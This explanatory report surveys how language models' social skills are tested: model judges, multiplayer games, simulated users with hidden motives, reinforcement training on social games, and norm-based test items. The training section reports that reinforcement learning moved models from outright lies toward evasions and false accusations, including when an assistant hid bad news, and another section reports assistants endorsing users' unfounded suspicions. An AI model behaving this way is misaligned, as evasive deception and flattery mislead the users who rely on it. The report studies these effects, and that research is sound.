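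People may not always be better judges than models. In UPHELD's pilot studies, raters could say whether a reply was reasonable but struggled to rank two reasonable replies, so the researchers dropped the ranking. A model judge would have ranked every pair, but its rankings would have been no more meaningful than the raters'.

Averaging over many conversations cancels out the judge's mistakes only if they don't favour particular models. In *SOTOPIA-π*, GPT-4's mistakes favoured the models that had been trained on its grades. It overrated the trained model by 1.42 points, and grading more conversations would not have reduced that error. The only way to find such an error is to have people grade some of the same conversations, and to repeat this whenever the model, the judge or the training changes.

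## What do games and simulations with a checkable result measure?

Some tests of social skill use conversations with a result that a program can check, so the scoring doesn't depend on a grader's taste. In a game, the rules determine who has won. In a simulation, the researcher can give a character a secret motive and ask the model being tested to identify that motive.

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) is a collection of 22 games for language models. The paper argues that fixed questions cannot test behaviour over many turns, and that models used as judges have biases, such as favouring long answers. Games scored by their rules avoid both problems. Developers can also use the result as a reward in training, and the model cannot raise it by flattering a judge. But somebody still has to choose the games and decide what earns points, and it may be unclear whether winning them takes social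 intelligence.

### Five games with conversation

In April 2026, Shoresh and colleagues published the communicate-predict-act study, in which eight language models played five games.

| Game | What the players do | Highest-rated model |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Form a group and agree how to divide the benefits | GPT-5 |
| Scheduler | Agree on one option when everyone prefers a different one and no agreement is worst for all | Qwen3-235B |
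| Tragedy of the Commons | Take from a shared resource that runs out if everyone takes too much | GPT-5 |
| Survivor | Make and break alliances until one player is left | GPT-5 |
| HUPI | Pick the highest whole number that nobody else picks | GPT-5 |

In each round, the players first talk in pairs, with a limited number of messages. Then each player privately predicts what every other player will do. Finally, they all reason about their own move and act at the same time. In the fishing version of Tragedy of the Commons, for example, two players might promise each other to fish lightly. Each then predicts whether the other will keep the promise and decides how many tonnes to catch.

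Every game had versions for two, three, four and five players, and the researchers ran 928 matches in total. Players had random names and equal starting positions. Each game also had two cover stories, so the researchers could check whether the wording changed how a model played. Survivor, for example, was a fight between cowboys in one story and between pirates in the other. The wording mattered much less than which model was playing.

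In a cooperative game, one bad player can lower everyone's score, so comparing players only within a match would not show which one was responsible. The researchers therefore also compared models that played separate matches of the same kind against the same opponents.

### What one rating can predict

Shoresh and colleagues used the results to fit an Elo rating for each model. GPT-5 was highest at 1603, followed by Qwen3-235B at 1551, and Mistral Small 3 was lowest at 1420. The 183-point gap between GPT-5 and Mistral means GPT-5 should do better about 74 per cent of the time, which fits the results, as Mistral did better in about a quarter of comparisons. The 52-point gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B means GPT-5 should do better only 57 per cent of the time.

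A statistic called AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well the ratings predict results. Suppose we pick at random one comparison that a model won and one that it lost. The AUC is the probability that the ratings gave the model a better chance in the one it won. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. The ratings scored 0.67, so they are useful but leave a lot unexplained.

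More complicated ratings hardly helped. Adjusting each model's rating for each game raised the AUC to 0.69, and giving each model up to seven separate skills kept it between 0.67 and 0.70. The researchers conclude that a single social intelligence factor modestly separates the models. On average, each game's ranking put about 84 per cent of model pairs in the same order as the overall ranking, though there were exceptions, such as GPT-5 coming only fourth in Scheduler. With only eight models, it is hard to tell whether the games measure one general skill or several that the stronger models happen to share.

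Model rankings are less consistent across a wider range of games. SocialGym, published in August 2026, includes haggling games, bluffing games, games with no talking, and games in which some players hide which side they are on. In a tournament between ten models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o had the highest overall ratings, but no model was best at every game. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model that came last overall, was first in three games. One of these was Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants try to smuggle goods past an inspector and often offer bribes. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84 per cent of the bags that came with a bribe. Since 85 per cent of the bags that came with a bribe contained contraband, this was a good strategy whether or not the model understood anything about merchants.

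Shoresh and colleagues also ran their games without the communication stage, and the differences between models became much smaller. They take this as evidence that the games measure social skill and not just analytical skill, since a model that was only better at calculating should keep its lead when nobody can talk. The control does show that much of the stronger models' lead came from conversation. But arguing and making deals in writing also takes verbal ability, which psychologists had great trouble separating from social ability in people. Without messages, players also know less about one another's plans, so the results may depend more on luck, which would narrow the differences between models.

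### Which behaviour went with winning?

A rating predicts the result from who is playing. Shoresh and colleagues also tried to predict it from what the players did, using seven measures of behaviour:

- Theory of mind: how accurately a player predicted the others' actions.
- Transparency: how accurately the others predicted the player's actions.
- Assertiveness: how far the player's choices imposed costs on others.
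- Influence: how much the player's messages changed the others' reasoning and decisions.
- Amenability: how much the others' messages changed the player's own.
- Planning: how far ahead the player reasoned.
- Learning: how well the player drew lessons from earlier rounds.

The AUC rose to 0.75 with these measures, and to 0.82 when their weights could vary by game. The researchers tested the predictions on models they had not used to fit the weights, so the improvement doesn't come from recognising which model was playing.

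The improvement from 0.67 to 0.82 is less impressive than it sounds, because the measures come from the same match whose result they predict. This is like predicting a football result from the number of shots each team took in that match, while using the ratings is like predicting it from the league table. Some measures are also close to the score itself. In Tragedy of the Commons, assertiveness is the share of the resource that a player takes, and taking more also raises the player's score. The 0.82 shows that the measures describe winning play fairly well, but not that they could predict the winner before a match.

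Influence and transparency had the largest weights, followed by learning and assertiveness. Theory of mind and planning had the smallest. Players who were easily influenced tended to do worse. Shoresh and colleagues suggest that it may be better to talk, influence events and adapt than to overthink the situation.

Two of the three qualities the researchers emphasise, influence and adaptability (the learning measure), depend on a model judge. GPT-5 mini read the messages and the players' private reasoning, and rated influence, amenability, planning and learning from 0 to 3. A second judge, from the Qwen family, gave the same score in 54 per cent of 25,847 cases, but in 19 per cent it differed by at least two points, a large gap on a four-value scale. The researchers reply that the first judge's ratings, made from limited parts of a match, still helped to predict its result. This is some evidence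 that the ratings are informative, though the judge could also be giving high marks for influence to players who are simply articulate. The researchers plan to compare the judge's ratings with people's.

Transparency does not depend on the judge, but in a two-player match, one player's transparency is by definition the other's accuracy at predicting. If Ana predicts Ben better than he predicts her, Ben is more transparent than Ana by the same amount. If Ben wins, this could mean that being predictable helps or that predicting well doesn't, and that match alone cannot show which. The larger matches can separate the two effects.

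The finding doesn't show that understanding others is unimportant. Every player had to predict the others' moves before acting, which may have helped models that would not otherwise have considered those moves. A model may also predict well but fail to use the prediction, as Llama 2 did at rock, paper, scissors.

### When the game tests something else

A game can measure the wrong skill even when its result is scored perfectly. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a game based on the video game *Among Us*. Crewmates walk around a grid of rooms to complete tasks, while hidden impostors sabotage the tasks and eliminate crewmates. At intervals, the players vote on whom to throw out. Players cannot talk, so crewmates have to identify impostors from their actions.

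The models had trouble moving around, and in a version with no impostors, even the best one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, completed only half of its tasks. Others walked back and forth between the same squares or kept opening and closing a door. A crew that can't reach its tasks will lose no matter how well it judges the other players, so the researchers added an optional "planning oracle", a program that finds a route and suggests the next step.

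With the oracle set to full, six models played one another in games of five crewmates against two impostors. At the start of a game, two of the six other players a crewmate can vote for are impostors, so a random guess would be right 33 per cent of the time. The crewmates averaged 29.9 per cent. Their accuracy stayed close to guessing when the researchers varied the number of rooms, although larger maps made the tasks harder. Shindo and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with social reasoning as well as navigation.

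However, the leaderboard still mostly reflects how well models navigate, rather than their social intelligence. Impostors won about 93 per cent of matches, which the researchers attributed mainly to crewmates running out of time for their tasks. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest rating as a crew on both maps. Llama 3.1 was the best at detecting impostors, and was right 32 per cent of the time, but it ranked only fourth.

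The detection score is more informative, but there is no human score to compare it with. People might not do much better when the only evidence is how a few figures move on a grid. The researchers say they left out discussion so that models couldn't make up for poor observation with persuasive talk. They also acknowledge that settings such as how soon an impostor can strike again may partly explain the impostors' advantage.

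SocialGym has a milder version of this problem. In its game Chameleon, the citizens share a secret word and try to find the one player, the Chameleon, who doesn't know it. Each citizen gives a clue that should be clear enough to satisfy the other citizens but too vague to reveal the word. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never used the word as a clue, but in the discussion afterwards GPT-5-mini named it in 70 per cent of its games and GPT-4o in 96 per cent. In one game, a citizen said that scrum, tackle, ruck and lineout all pointed to rugby. A caught Chameleon guessed the word in 63 per cent of games when somebody had named it, and in 15 per cent when nobody had.

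The models seem to have failed to keep track of who was listening, but some of the leaks may come from how a model read the instructions. The rules list the Chameleon as taking part in the discussion, but the instructions do not warn citizens that it reads their messages. These two models had the highest ratings in the tournament, so the example also shows why it is useful to examine how models play as well as which one wins.

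### A motive fixed in advance

Some simulations have a right answer but no winner. People often ask chatbots what somebody else meant, and Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (November 2026) examines this use. The researchers give one simulated character a hidden motive and let it interact with several others, one of whom represents the user. The simulated user then tells the assistant being tested what happened, and the assistant has to infer the hidden motive.

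Suppose an employee complains that a colleague keeps picking on them, but the colleague is actually trying to help. The researchers chose the colleague's motive, so they know the right answer, which nobody could be sure of in real life. They can also vary the user's personality, for example by making the user more confident or more insecure, and see how the assistant copes.

According to *AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026), a report from the Chinese news outlet Phoenix (凤凰网), Google tested 12 models and released more than 20,000 examples. The models were clearly less accurate when they had only the user's account than when they could see the events directly, and a biased account lowered their accuracy further. They sometimes endorsed and strengthened unfounded suspicions. They also tended to need more detail than people did to reach the right answer. The report doesn't give percentages for any of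 these effects.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when a user leaves out evidence such as the colleague's offer of help. Endorsing the suspicion is worse, because an assistant that can't tell whether it is justified should say so or ask. Longer conversations gave the models a chance to ask, but did not reliably help. The models tended to stay consistent with their earlier statements, so they could reinforce an early mistake.

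Assigning a motive to a simulated character provides a known correct answer, but the character's behavior may not reveal that motive. A simulated colleague instructed to be helpful, for example, might behave so coldly that no observer would guess it. Testing a model on both the full events and the user's account of them partly addresses this problem. If the model can identify the motive from the events but not from the account, the events contained enough evidence and the account did not preserve it.

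A tester can also decide in advance what a character should end up believing. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues had models move objects and direct people around to give another character a particular belief. The models could not just tell the character what to think. On 600 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80 per cent of the time and was the only one of six models to beat a group of people, although its performance was less stable when the context changed. These tasks test whether a model can use its understanding of beliefs, and unlike most of the games, they include a human comparison.

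### Training models to win

If games exercise social skills, practice at some games should improve a model's play in others. He, Li and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (November 2026). They used three SocialGym games in which players hide which side they are on for practice, and three others to check whether any improvement carried over.

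Qwen3-4B, a small model, first learned to imitate the moves of stronger models in games they had won. It then learned by reinforcement, which made moves more likely if they led to a win and less likely if they led to a loss. Training used no judge. The opponent was Gemma-3-27B, which started out much stronger. The table shows Qwen3-4B's win rate after each stage.

| Stage | Games used in training | New games |
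|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 updates of reinforcement | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |

The model clearly got better at the games it practised. Its gain on new games is less certain, because the researchers chose the 180-update version based on its results on those games. When they repeated the run, the model won 81.4 per cent of the practised games after 180 updates but only 38.1 per cent of the new ones, no better than before training. Ten shorter runs averaged 45.8 per cent on new games, which is probably a fairer estimate of how well the trained model plays them.

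An even smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, reached 80.8 per cent on the practised games after the same training, compared with 64.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini. On the new games, it won 36.7 per cent and GPT-5-mini won 56.1 per cent. Anyone who tested the two only on the practised games would wrongly conclude that Qwen3-1.7B plays social games better in general.

The model learned some recognisable social behaviour. In Werewolves, where villagers try to find the werewolves among them, villagers shared what they knew more often and coordinated their votes. The model also got better at playing the villagers against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played against in training. When it played the werewolves, its win rate rose from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent against Gemma after reinforcement learning but stayed at 37.5 per cent against Qwen, so it had probably learned how to fool Gemma in particular.

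Players also began copying one another's speeches almost word for word, apparently to line up votes or to blend in. This helped them win but lowered their believability scores from a model judge. A reward based only on the result doesn't discourage players from sounding absurd.

### Is winning the same as behaving well?

Reinforcement learning changed how the hidden players deceived. The share of their speeches that accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22 per cent after imitation training to 40 per cent after 240 reinforcement updates, while the share that stated a known falsehood fell from 13 to 7 per cent. An accusation is safer than a false statement of fact because the record of the game cannot disprove it.

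A similar change appeared outside the games, in conversations where an assistant had a reason to hide bad news. Outright lies fell from 47 to 31 per cent of conversations, while partial lies, such as evasions, rose from 27 to 45 per cent. The share of truthful conversations did not change significantly. A model labelled the speeches in the games, with no human evaluation, so the exact figures may be inaccurate. The researchers recommend watching for such changes whenever developers train social agents on results.

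Deception is part of these games, so a person who lies well at Werewolf hasn't done anything wrong. But it becomes a problem when someone reads the score as a measure of how well a model deals with people. Shoresh and colleagues reply that honesty benefits players who meet repeatedly, which is true within a match. But their players have random names and no memory of earlier matches, so betraying an ally in the last round has no later consequences, whereas a person who betrays a colleague still has to work with them afterward.

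Games can also penalise behaviour that would be decent or sensible in ordinary life. In SocialGym's game of Bargaining, the player with more tokens wins, so accepting an offer of less than half of them is bad play. GPT-5-mini accepted 81 per cent of such offers. GPT-4o rejected 78 per cent, losing tokens but making the other player lose more. Outside a contest, taking a smaller share and staying on good terms may be reasonable, but the game gives no credit for a good relationship. He and colleagues acknowledge that many real interactions, such as settling a disagreement or building trust over years, have no clear winner and cannot be reduced to one score.

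Scoring how an agent reached a result can improve on scoring the result alone. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* has agents arrange meetings and buy things on a user's behalf. It measures both how much of the available value the agent gets for the user and whether the agent went about it competently. The second measure helps catch an agent that gets a good price by luck. Microsoft found that leading models usually completed the task but often accepted inconvenient times or poor deals, even when instructed to act in the user's interest. Both measures assess how well the agent serves the user, so an agent that misled the seller might still score well.

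### Are simulated people enough like people?

The players in the communicate-predict-act study, SocialGym and SocialGrid were all language models, and a language model also played the person telling the story in Google's simulation. Ratings from these tests measure how well a model does against other models. GPT-5 might easily influence Mistral but have much less effect on a suspicious human.

It makes sense to start with models because, as Shoresh and colleagues point out, running hundreds of controlled matches with people is expensive, and people change their behaviour when someone tries to measure it. A model has no memory of earlier matches unless the researcher supplies one, so it can play the same game many times under the same conditions. The researchers say their setup can include human players and that they plan to add them.

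Two studies from July 2026 suggest that language models and people can reason differently about choices. Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, found differences between human and model reasoning in games about predicting and inspecting other players. They call for more research before anyone uses models to simulate people in such settings. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) examined a market-research test of sunscreen ideas. People's stated reasons helped to predict their choices, but the reasons that language models produced did not reliably lead to those choices in the same way. A simulator can therefore predict which product people will prefer but give the wrong reasons for that preference.

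In a test of motives, the reasons for a choice matter more than the choice itself. A real employee who feels picked on may leave a colleague's kindness out of their account because they are ashamed of needing help, or because they never noticed it. A simulated employee leaves out whatever a language model expects an insecure person to leave out. If these omissions differ, an assistant could become very good at seeing through simulated users and still be misled by real ones.

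## How is a social norm turned into a test item?

A social norm is a group's shared expectation about how people in a given role and situation, such as guests at a dinner, should behave. Most norms are unwritten, and people who follow one may never have put it into words. To test a language model on a norm, a researcher has to turn it into a question with an answer key. Seemingly minor choices, such as how to word the question for the people who set the key, can change which answer counts as correct.

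### What people do and what they approve of

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separates two meanings of the word "norm": a descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people usually do what others approve of.

The researchers studied littering, which many people do even though most disapprove of it. In one experiment, they left handbills on the windscreens of cars in a hospital car park that had no bins. When they had covered the floor with litter beforehand, 41 per cent of returning drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11 per cent when the floor was clean. The difference was larger when an accomplice drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of the driver, with 54 per cent littering on the dirty floor and 6 per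 cent on the clean one. There is no reason to think that the drivers who found a dirty floor approved of littering any more than the others did, so inferring the injunctive norm from their behaviour would give the wrong answer.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri brings both kinds of expectation into one definition in *The Rules We Live By* (2006). On her account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

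- They believe that enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation).
- They believe that enough other people expect them to follow it, and perhaps would punish them for breaking it (a normative expectation).

Dividing a cake equally counts as a social norm in this sense if you would take a bigger slice after learning that nobody else shares equally or expects you to. Brushing your teeth in the morning does not, because you would do it whatever you thought other people did.

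A norm of this kind can survive even if hardly anyone likes it. Bicchieri describes women who dislike wearing a veil but wear one because each believes that the others think she should. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives a milder case, in which all the landlords surveyed were willing to rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would be.

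The encyclopedia also describes a rival definition, which Brennan and colleagues proposed in 2013. Under it, a principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of members hold attitudes that support it, and a significant proportion know this. A rule that everyone privately rejects could therefore be a norm under Bicchieri's definition but not under Brennan's. A tester who accepts Bicchieri's definition needs to ask people what they believe about others, while one who accepts Brennan's also needs to ask people what they approve of.

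### Three things called a preference

Suppose Priya is having dinner at her colleague Tom's home, and his stew is too salty. She would rather not mention it, because she thinks that guests generally keep quiet about such things and that Tom and the others expect her to. Bicchieri calls this a conditional preference, because it depends on what Priya believes others do and expect. If everyone else were complaining about the food, she might join in.

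A rater's preference can differ from the social norm. A rater choosing between two things Priya might say might pick the remark about the salt because it is funnier, or because he admires frankness, while knowing that most people would disapprove of it. His choice is evidence of what he likes, and of the norm only if he was trying to apply it.

Researchers also say that a model prefers the reply it writes or selects. A model that keeps quiet about the salt may do so because its developers rewarded politeness in training, in which case it would keep quiet whatever the other guests expected. To check, a tester can change the expectations in a second version of the story, where Tom and his guests belong to a cooking club that meets to criticise its members' dishes. If the model still praises the bread and says nothing about the stew, its choice in the first version is poor evidence that it was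 responding to a norm.

### From a dinner party to a test item

The norm that guests don't criticise the host's cooking is too vague to test until the tester specifies the group, the roles and the situation. For example, Priya and Tom might be British office workers in their thirties. She is visiting his home for the first time, four other colleagues are at the table, and Tom hasn't asked for anyone's opinion. Each detail can affect what Priya should say. She could probably say the stew was too salty if she were Tom's sister, and she should say so if he were about to serve it to paying customers.

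In *NormGenesis*, Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) turned social norms into 10,800 conversations in American English, Chinese and Korean. They started with 12 categories, such as apologies, criticism and thanks, and had a language model draft ten specific norms per category for each language. Native speakers or cultural experts then checked the norms. The model turned each norm into a short scenario, then expanded it to three to five sentences that specified the characters' relationship, their emotions, and how formally they should speak. Finally, it wrote a conversation in which somebody follows the norm, breaks it, or breaks it and then repairs the damage.

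The tester then writes one reply that follows the norm and one that breaks it. Priya could say, "Thanks for cooking tonight. The bread is lovely, and it's great to be here," or "Thanks for cooking tonight. The stew is salty, but it's great to be here." Both replies have 14 words and a friendly tone. If the second were "This is inedible," a model could find the right answer by avoiding the nastier sentence. The polite reply is also true. If Priya called the stew delicious, she would follow the norm against criticism but break the norm against lying, and a model could choose the wrong answer because it prioritized honesty.

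Matching the tone is harder than counting words, because tone is itself subject to norms. Hong and colleagues give an example from an earlier method of generating Korean conversations, in which someone reassures a friend and adds that the friend should be more careful next time. Though the words are kind, the researchers thought they sounded too formal or moralising between friends. Their own final comparison of models has a related weakness, because judges chose between replies on social appropriateness, fluency and overall quality together. A model could therefore win by writing more fluently, even if its replies were no more socially appropriate.

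### Three questions, three answer keys

Next, the tester has to decide what to ask the raters who will set the key. Suppose we add a third reply, the white lie: "Thanks for cooking tonight. The stew is delicious, and it's great to be here." The table shows invented answers from three groups of 100 raters, with each group asked a different question.

| Priya's reply | What would you say? | What do most guests say? | What do most people approve of? |
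|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the bread | 35 | 30 | **60** |
| Says the stew is salty | **45** | 5 | 10 |
| Calls the stew delicious | 20 | **65** | 30 |

If the most common answer becomes the key, each question produces a different key. In this example, many raters like to think they would be honest, most think other guests would lie, and most think people approve of tactful silence. A model that praises the bread would be right only under the key based on what most guests would say. That question concerns the descriptive norm, and the question about approval concerns the injunctive norm. The question about what the rater would say concerns neither, though it is probably the most natural one to ask.

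There is evidence that real raters distinguish between what people would do and what they should do. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), which Bicchieri co-wrote, 871 people read short descriptions of someone breaking a norm and said how an observer would respond and how the observer should respond. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person and informing an authority. Raters expected observers to gossip but did not think observers should.

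The answers also depended on how well the observer knew the offender. Doing nothing made up 22 per cent of responses when the observer was a close friend or relative, 38 per cent for colleagues and acquaintances, and 60 per cent for strangers. Across the same three groups, verbal or physical confrontation fell from 35 per cent to 12.5 per cent and then 8 per cent. So an item about how a fellow guest should react to Priya's remark needs to specify whether that guest is her husband or someone she met an hour ago.

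Rai and colleagues gave the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models predicted more punishment than people did. When asked what observers would do, they overpredicted gossip, the open models by up to 66 per cent for colleagues and acquaintances. When asked what observers should do, they shifted from gossip to verbal confrontation, while people favoured restraint under both questions. Each description had only about six raters on average, and their agreement was moderate, so the answer key for any single description is not very reliable. The general pattern is more reliable because it is based on 450 descriptions. A test that asked only whether the original behaviour was wrong would not have revealed this pattern.

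### Paying people to match one another

Some raters who are asked what most people approve of will give their own opinion instead, and raters lose nothing by answering carelessly. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, dealt with this by paying people to predict one another's ratings.

The study's 199 participants first read a practice example in which somebody finds a wallet in a coffee shop and can take it, ask whose it is, leave it alone or hand it to the manager. They rated each action on a scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The researchers told them that they would later pick one action at random from the real tasks, and that anyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session would receive an extra $5 or $10, depending on the location.

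This turns the rating into a coordination game, in which players do well by making the same choice as the others. A participant who admires frank guests would still do best to rate Priya's remark about the salt as inappropriate if she expects most other participants to do so. Players who cannot talk to one another need an obvious choice to settle on, and Krupka and Weber thought a shared norm would provide one. They left out a neutral rating because people might have chosen it simply for being in the middle.

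To calculate an action's average rating, N, the researchers scored the four possible ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. In one of the real tasks, a person with $10 could give any part of it to a stranger who had nothing. For giving $2, 35 per cent of participants chose the lowest rating, 51 per cent the next, 10 per cent the next and 4 per cent the highest:

N = (0.35 × −1) + (0.51 × −1/3) + (0.10 × 1/3) + (0.04 × 1) ≈ −0.44

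(The published figure comes from the unrounded percentages.) In another version, both people started with $5 and the first could take money from the second. Taking $3 left them with the same $8 and $2, but it scored −0.67, and the most common rating dropped from "somewhat inappropriate" to "very inappropriate." Raters judged the action as well as its result, which is one reason a test item has to say exactly what somebody did.

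Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to predict how other people would behave with real money. They assumed that a person weighs an action's financial value, V, against its appropriateness:

u = V + γN

where γ is how much the person cares about following norms. They estimated that people would give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate, and the ratings accounted for much of the change in behaviour between versions of the game. That makes them better supported than most answer keys for social tests, which nobody has compared with what people do. The ratings don't seem to depend much on a rater's own position either. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), whose paper is also called *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found them stable whether the raters were giving the money, receiving it or not involved.

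The method can still reproduce a shared mistake. If every landlord wrongly thinks that other landlords disapprove of unmarried couples, they can all earn the bonus by rating it inappropriate to rent to one. This is not a problem under Bicchieri's definition, because the mistaken expectations are part of what holds a norm in place. Under Brennan's definition, the answer key would record a norm that does not exist.

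### Scoring the answer

Once there is an answer key, the tester can ask the model which reply most people would approve of, or ask it to write Priya's reply itself. Choosing a reply tests whether the model knows the norm, while writing one tests whether it follows the norm, so the two scores should have different names. If raters have scored every reply, the tester can also give partial credit. Suppose the Krupka–Weber ratings were 0.8 for praising the bread, 0.3 for the white lie and −0.5 for mentioning the salt. The white lie would then be a much smaller mistake than mentioning the salt.

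A tester can't tell from a single item whether a model knows the norm or always picks the politest option. If Priya is at the cooking club instead, the remark about the salt becomes the right answer, so the tester can use both versions and give credit only when the model gets both right. With two replies to choose from, a model that guessed at random would get a quarter of the pairs right (½ × ½). A model that always chose praise would get half of the individual items right but none of the pairs.

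### Collections of written norms

Most of the material for such items came from large collections that researchers paid people to write. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) started with 104,000 one-sentence situations from an advice column, a set of short stories and two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Crowd workers read each situation and wrote between one and five "rules of thumb", as if explaining the basics of acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. One of the 292,000 rules is "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."

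Rules that apply to the same situation can conflict. For punching a friend who stole from you, the examples include rules that it is unacceptable to injure people, that people shouldn't steal, that it is bad to betray a friend, and that it is OK to want revenge. Workers labelled the rules with details such as which person each one applies to, how many people would probably agree with it, and how much pressure people feel to comply. But the rules don't specify which one takes priority, so anyone building a test from the collection has to decide separately.

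The labels also mix up what people commonly do and what they think one ought to do, which Cialdini and colleagues had separated. Forbes and colleagues treat cultural pressure as the descriptive side of a norm and legality as the prescriptive side. Yet people can feel strong pressure not to do something legal and common, such as gossiping. The label for expected agreement is closer to what Krupka and Weber measured, though workers earned nothing extra for accurate estimates. The collection covers English-speaking North America, and the researchers didn't expect all of its judgements to hold elsewhere.

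A rule such as "don't criticise the host's cooking" also has exceptions, which a list of short rules leaves out. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) attaches each norm to details of the situation and includes sets of cases in which changing a detail can change the judgement, much as moving Priya to the cooking club does. The researchers had no data on how quickly the collection would go out of date. As manners change, models tested on it would gradually start to lose marks for answers that fit current manners.

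### Predicting the average rating

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on unwritten everyday norms, and the models did very well. The test combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, reading and kissing, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church, to give 555 combinations. In January 2023, 555 participants from the United States (the matching number is a coincidence) each rated 50 of the combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

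The researchers then asked four models to estimate the average rating Americans would give. They asked five times for each combination and averaged the answers. The table shows how far each model's estimates were from the human average, and what share of participants were further from it than the model. The last column repeats the comparison with the models' estimates rounded to whole numbers, because participants could give only whole numbers.

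| Model | Average error, in points | People it beat | People it beat after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

These results show that a model can learn a great deal about American manners from text, but not that it understands them better than almost every American, because each model tried to predict the average rating, while each person gave their own.

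Suppose five people rate singing on a bus as 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. The average is 4, and their distances from it are 3, 2, 0, 2 and 3. A model that guesses 4.5 is off by half a point, which is closer to the average than four of the five people. The person who gave a 4 may be far from the average on the next question. Someone who dislikes noise and rates everything on a bus two points below the average will be off by two points every time, even if she knows what other people think. Averaging cancels out many such differences between people, and the model only has to predict the average.

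We can estimate how large the advantage is. The typical standard error of the human averages was 0.32, and the researchers report about 40 ratings for each combination, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about two points (0.32 × √40 ≈ 2.0). If the ratings followed a normal curve, one person would be about 1.6 points from the average, and the average of n people would be about 1.6/√n points from it. This matches GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 when n is between five and six. So, very roughly, asking GPT-4.5 was as good as averaging the answers of five or six Americans, which is useful but much less startling than beating all 555 of them.

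Strimling and colleagues recognise that the tasks differ. They defend the comparison by arguing that someone who rates appropriateness is reporting a shared standard, not a personal taste. This is probably partly true, since few people would call shouting in church appropriate just because they enjoy it. But it can't be entirely true of someone who knows she is stricter than most. The researchers suggest that future studies could make the comparison fairer by giving people the models' task and paying them for accuracy, as Krupka and Weber did.

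The models tended to err in the same direction. The correlations between their errors ranged from .29 to .60, so averaging several models would not cancel errors as well as averaging independent people would. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 rated it 2.73 and Claude Sonnet 4 rated it even lower. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people imagined reading a hymn book or a Bible, while the models interpreted the item as ignoring the service to read some other book. If so, a few more words in the item might have removed the disagreement.

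### Advice in the model's own words

All of these methods give the model a behaviour to judge, but in real life much of the skill is thinking of something suitable to do. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore let models answer freely in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (2026). They took 3,023 dilemmas from *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme on which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners. In one, a man wonders whether he can set a limit because his wife hardly ever takes off her headphones, even when their children talk to her.

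The researchers gave each model the dilemma in Danish, with no sign that it was a test. Another model then split the panel's discussion and the tested model's answer into separate solutions, and noted whether the speaker recommended or advised against each one. A third model counted solutions as matching only if they involved the same actions in the same order, under the same conditions and with the same people.

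Let A be the number of matches on which the panel and the model agree, and C the number on which one recommends what the other advises against. The two scores are:

Stated agreement = A / (all the model's solutions + all the panel's solutions)

Explicit agreement = A / (A + C)

Suppose the panel lists four solutions to the headphone problem, the model lists eight, and three appear on both lists. The panel and the model both recommend two of these, talking to the wife and agreeing on times without headphones. The model also suggests the third, simply accepting the situation, but the panel advises against it. Stated agreement is 2/12, or 0.17, and explicit agreement is 2/3, or 0.67. The researchers' overall score is the average of the two, 0.42.

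Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small open model, had the highest overall score at 0.568. Gemma 3 27B (0.522), GPT-5 (0.521) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.516) were too close to separate, and Odin Large, from a Danish company, had the lowest at 0.484. These scores are better than they look, because a model that listed the same four solutions as the panel would score only 0.75 overall (A would be 4 and stated agreement would be 4/8). But without a score for a second panel of Danes, we can't tell what a well-informed person would score.

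Mistral Small's lead may reflect its style more than its knowledge of Denmark. Its answers were shorter and vaguer than those of Mistral's large model, which tended to write long lists of instructions. Vague advice such as "talk to her about it" matches a panellist's advice more easily than "ask her to take them off between five and eight". The specific advice might help the husband more, but it would count as a solution the panel never mentioned.

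Human annotators checked the separate steps. They found problems in 4.2 per cent of the matching decisions, but in about a quarter of the 300 written-up dilemmas they examined, most often because the write-up left out something important. Nobody has compared the final scores with people's judgements of whether a model's advice fits Danish norms.

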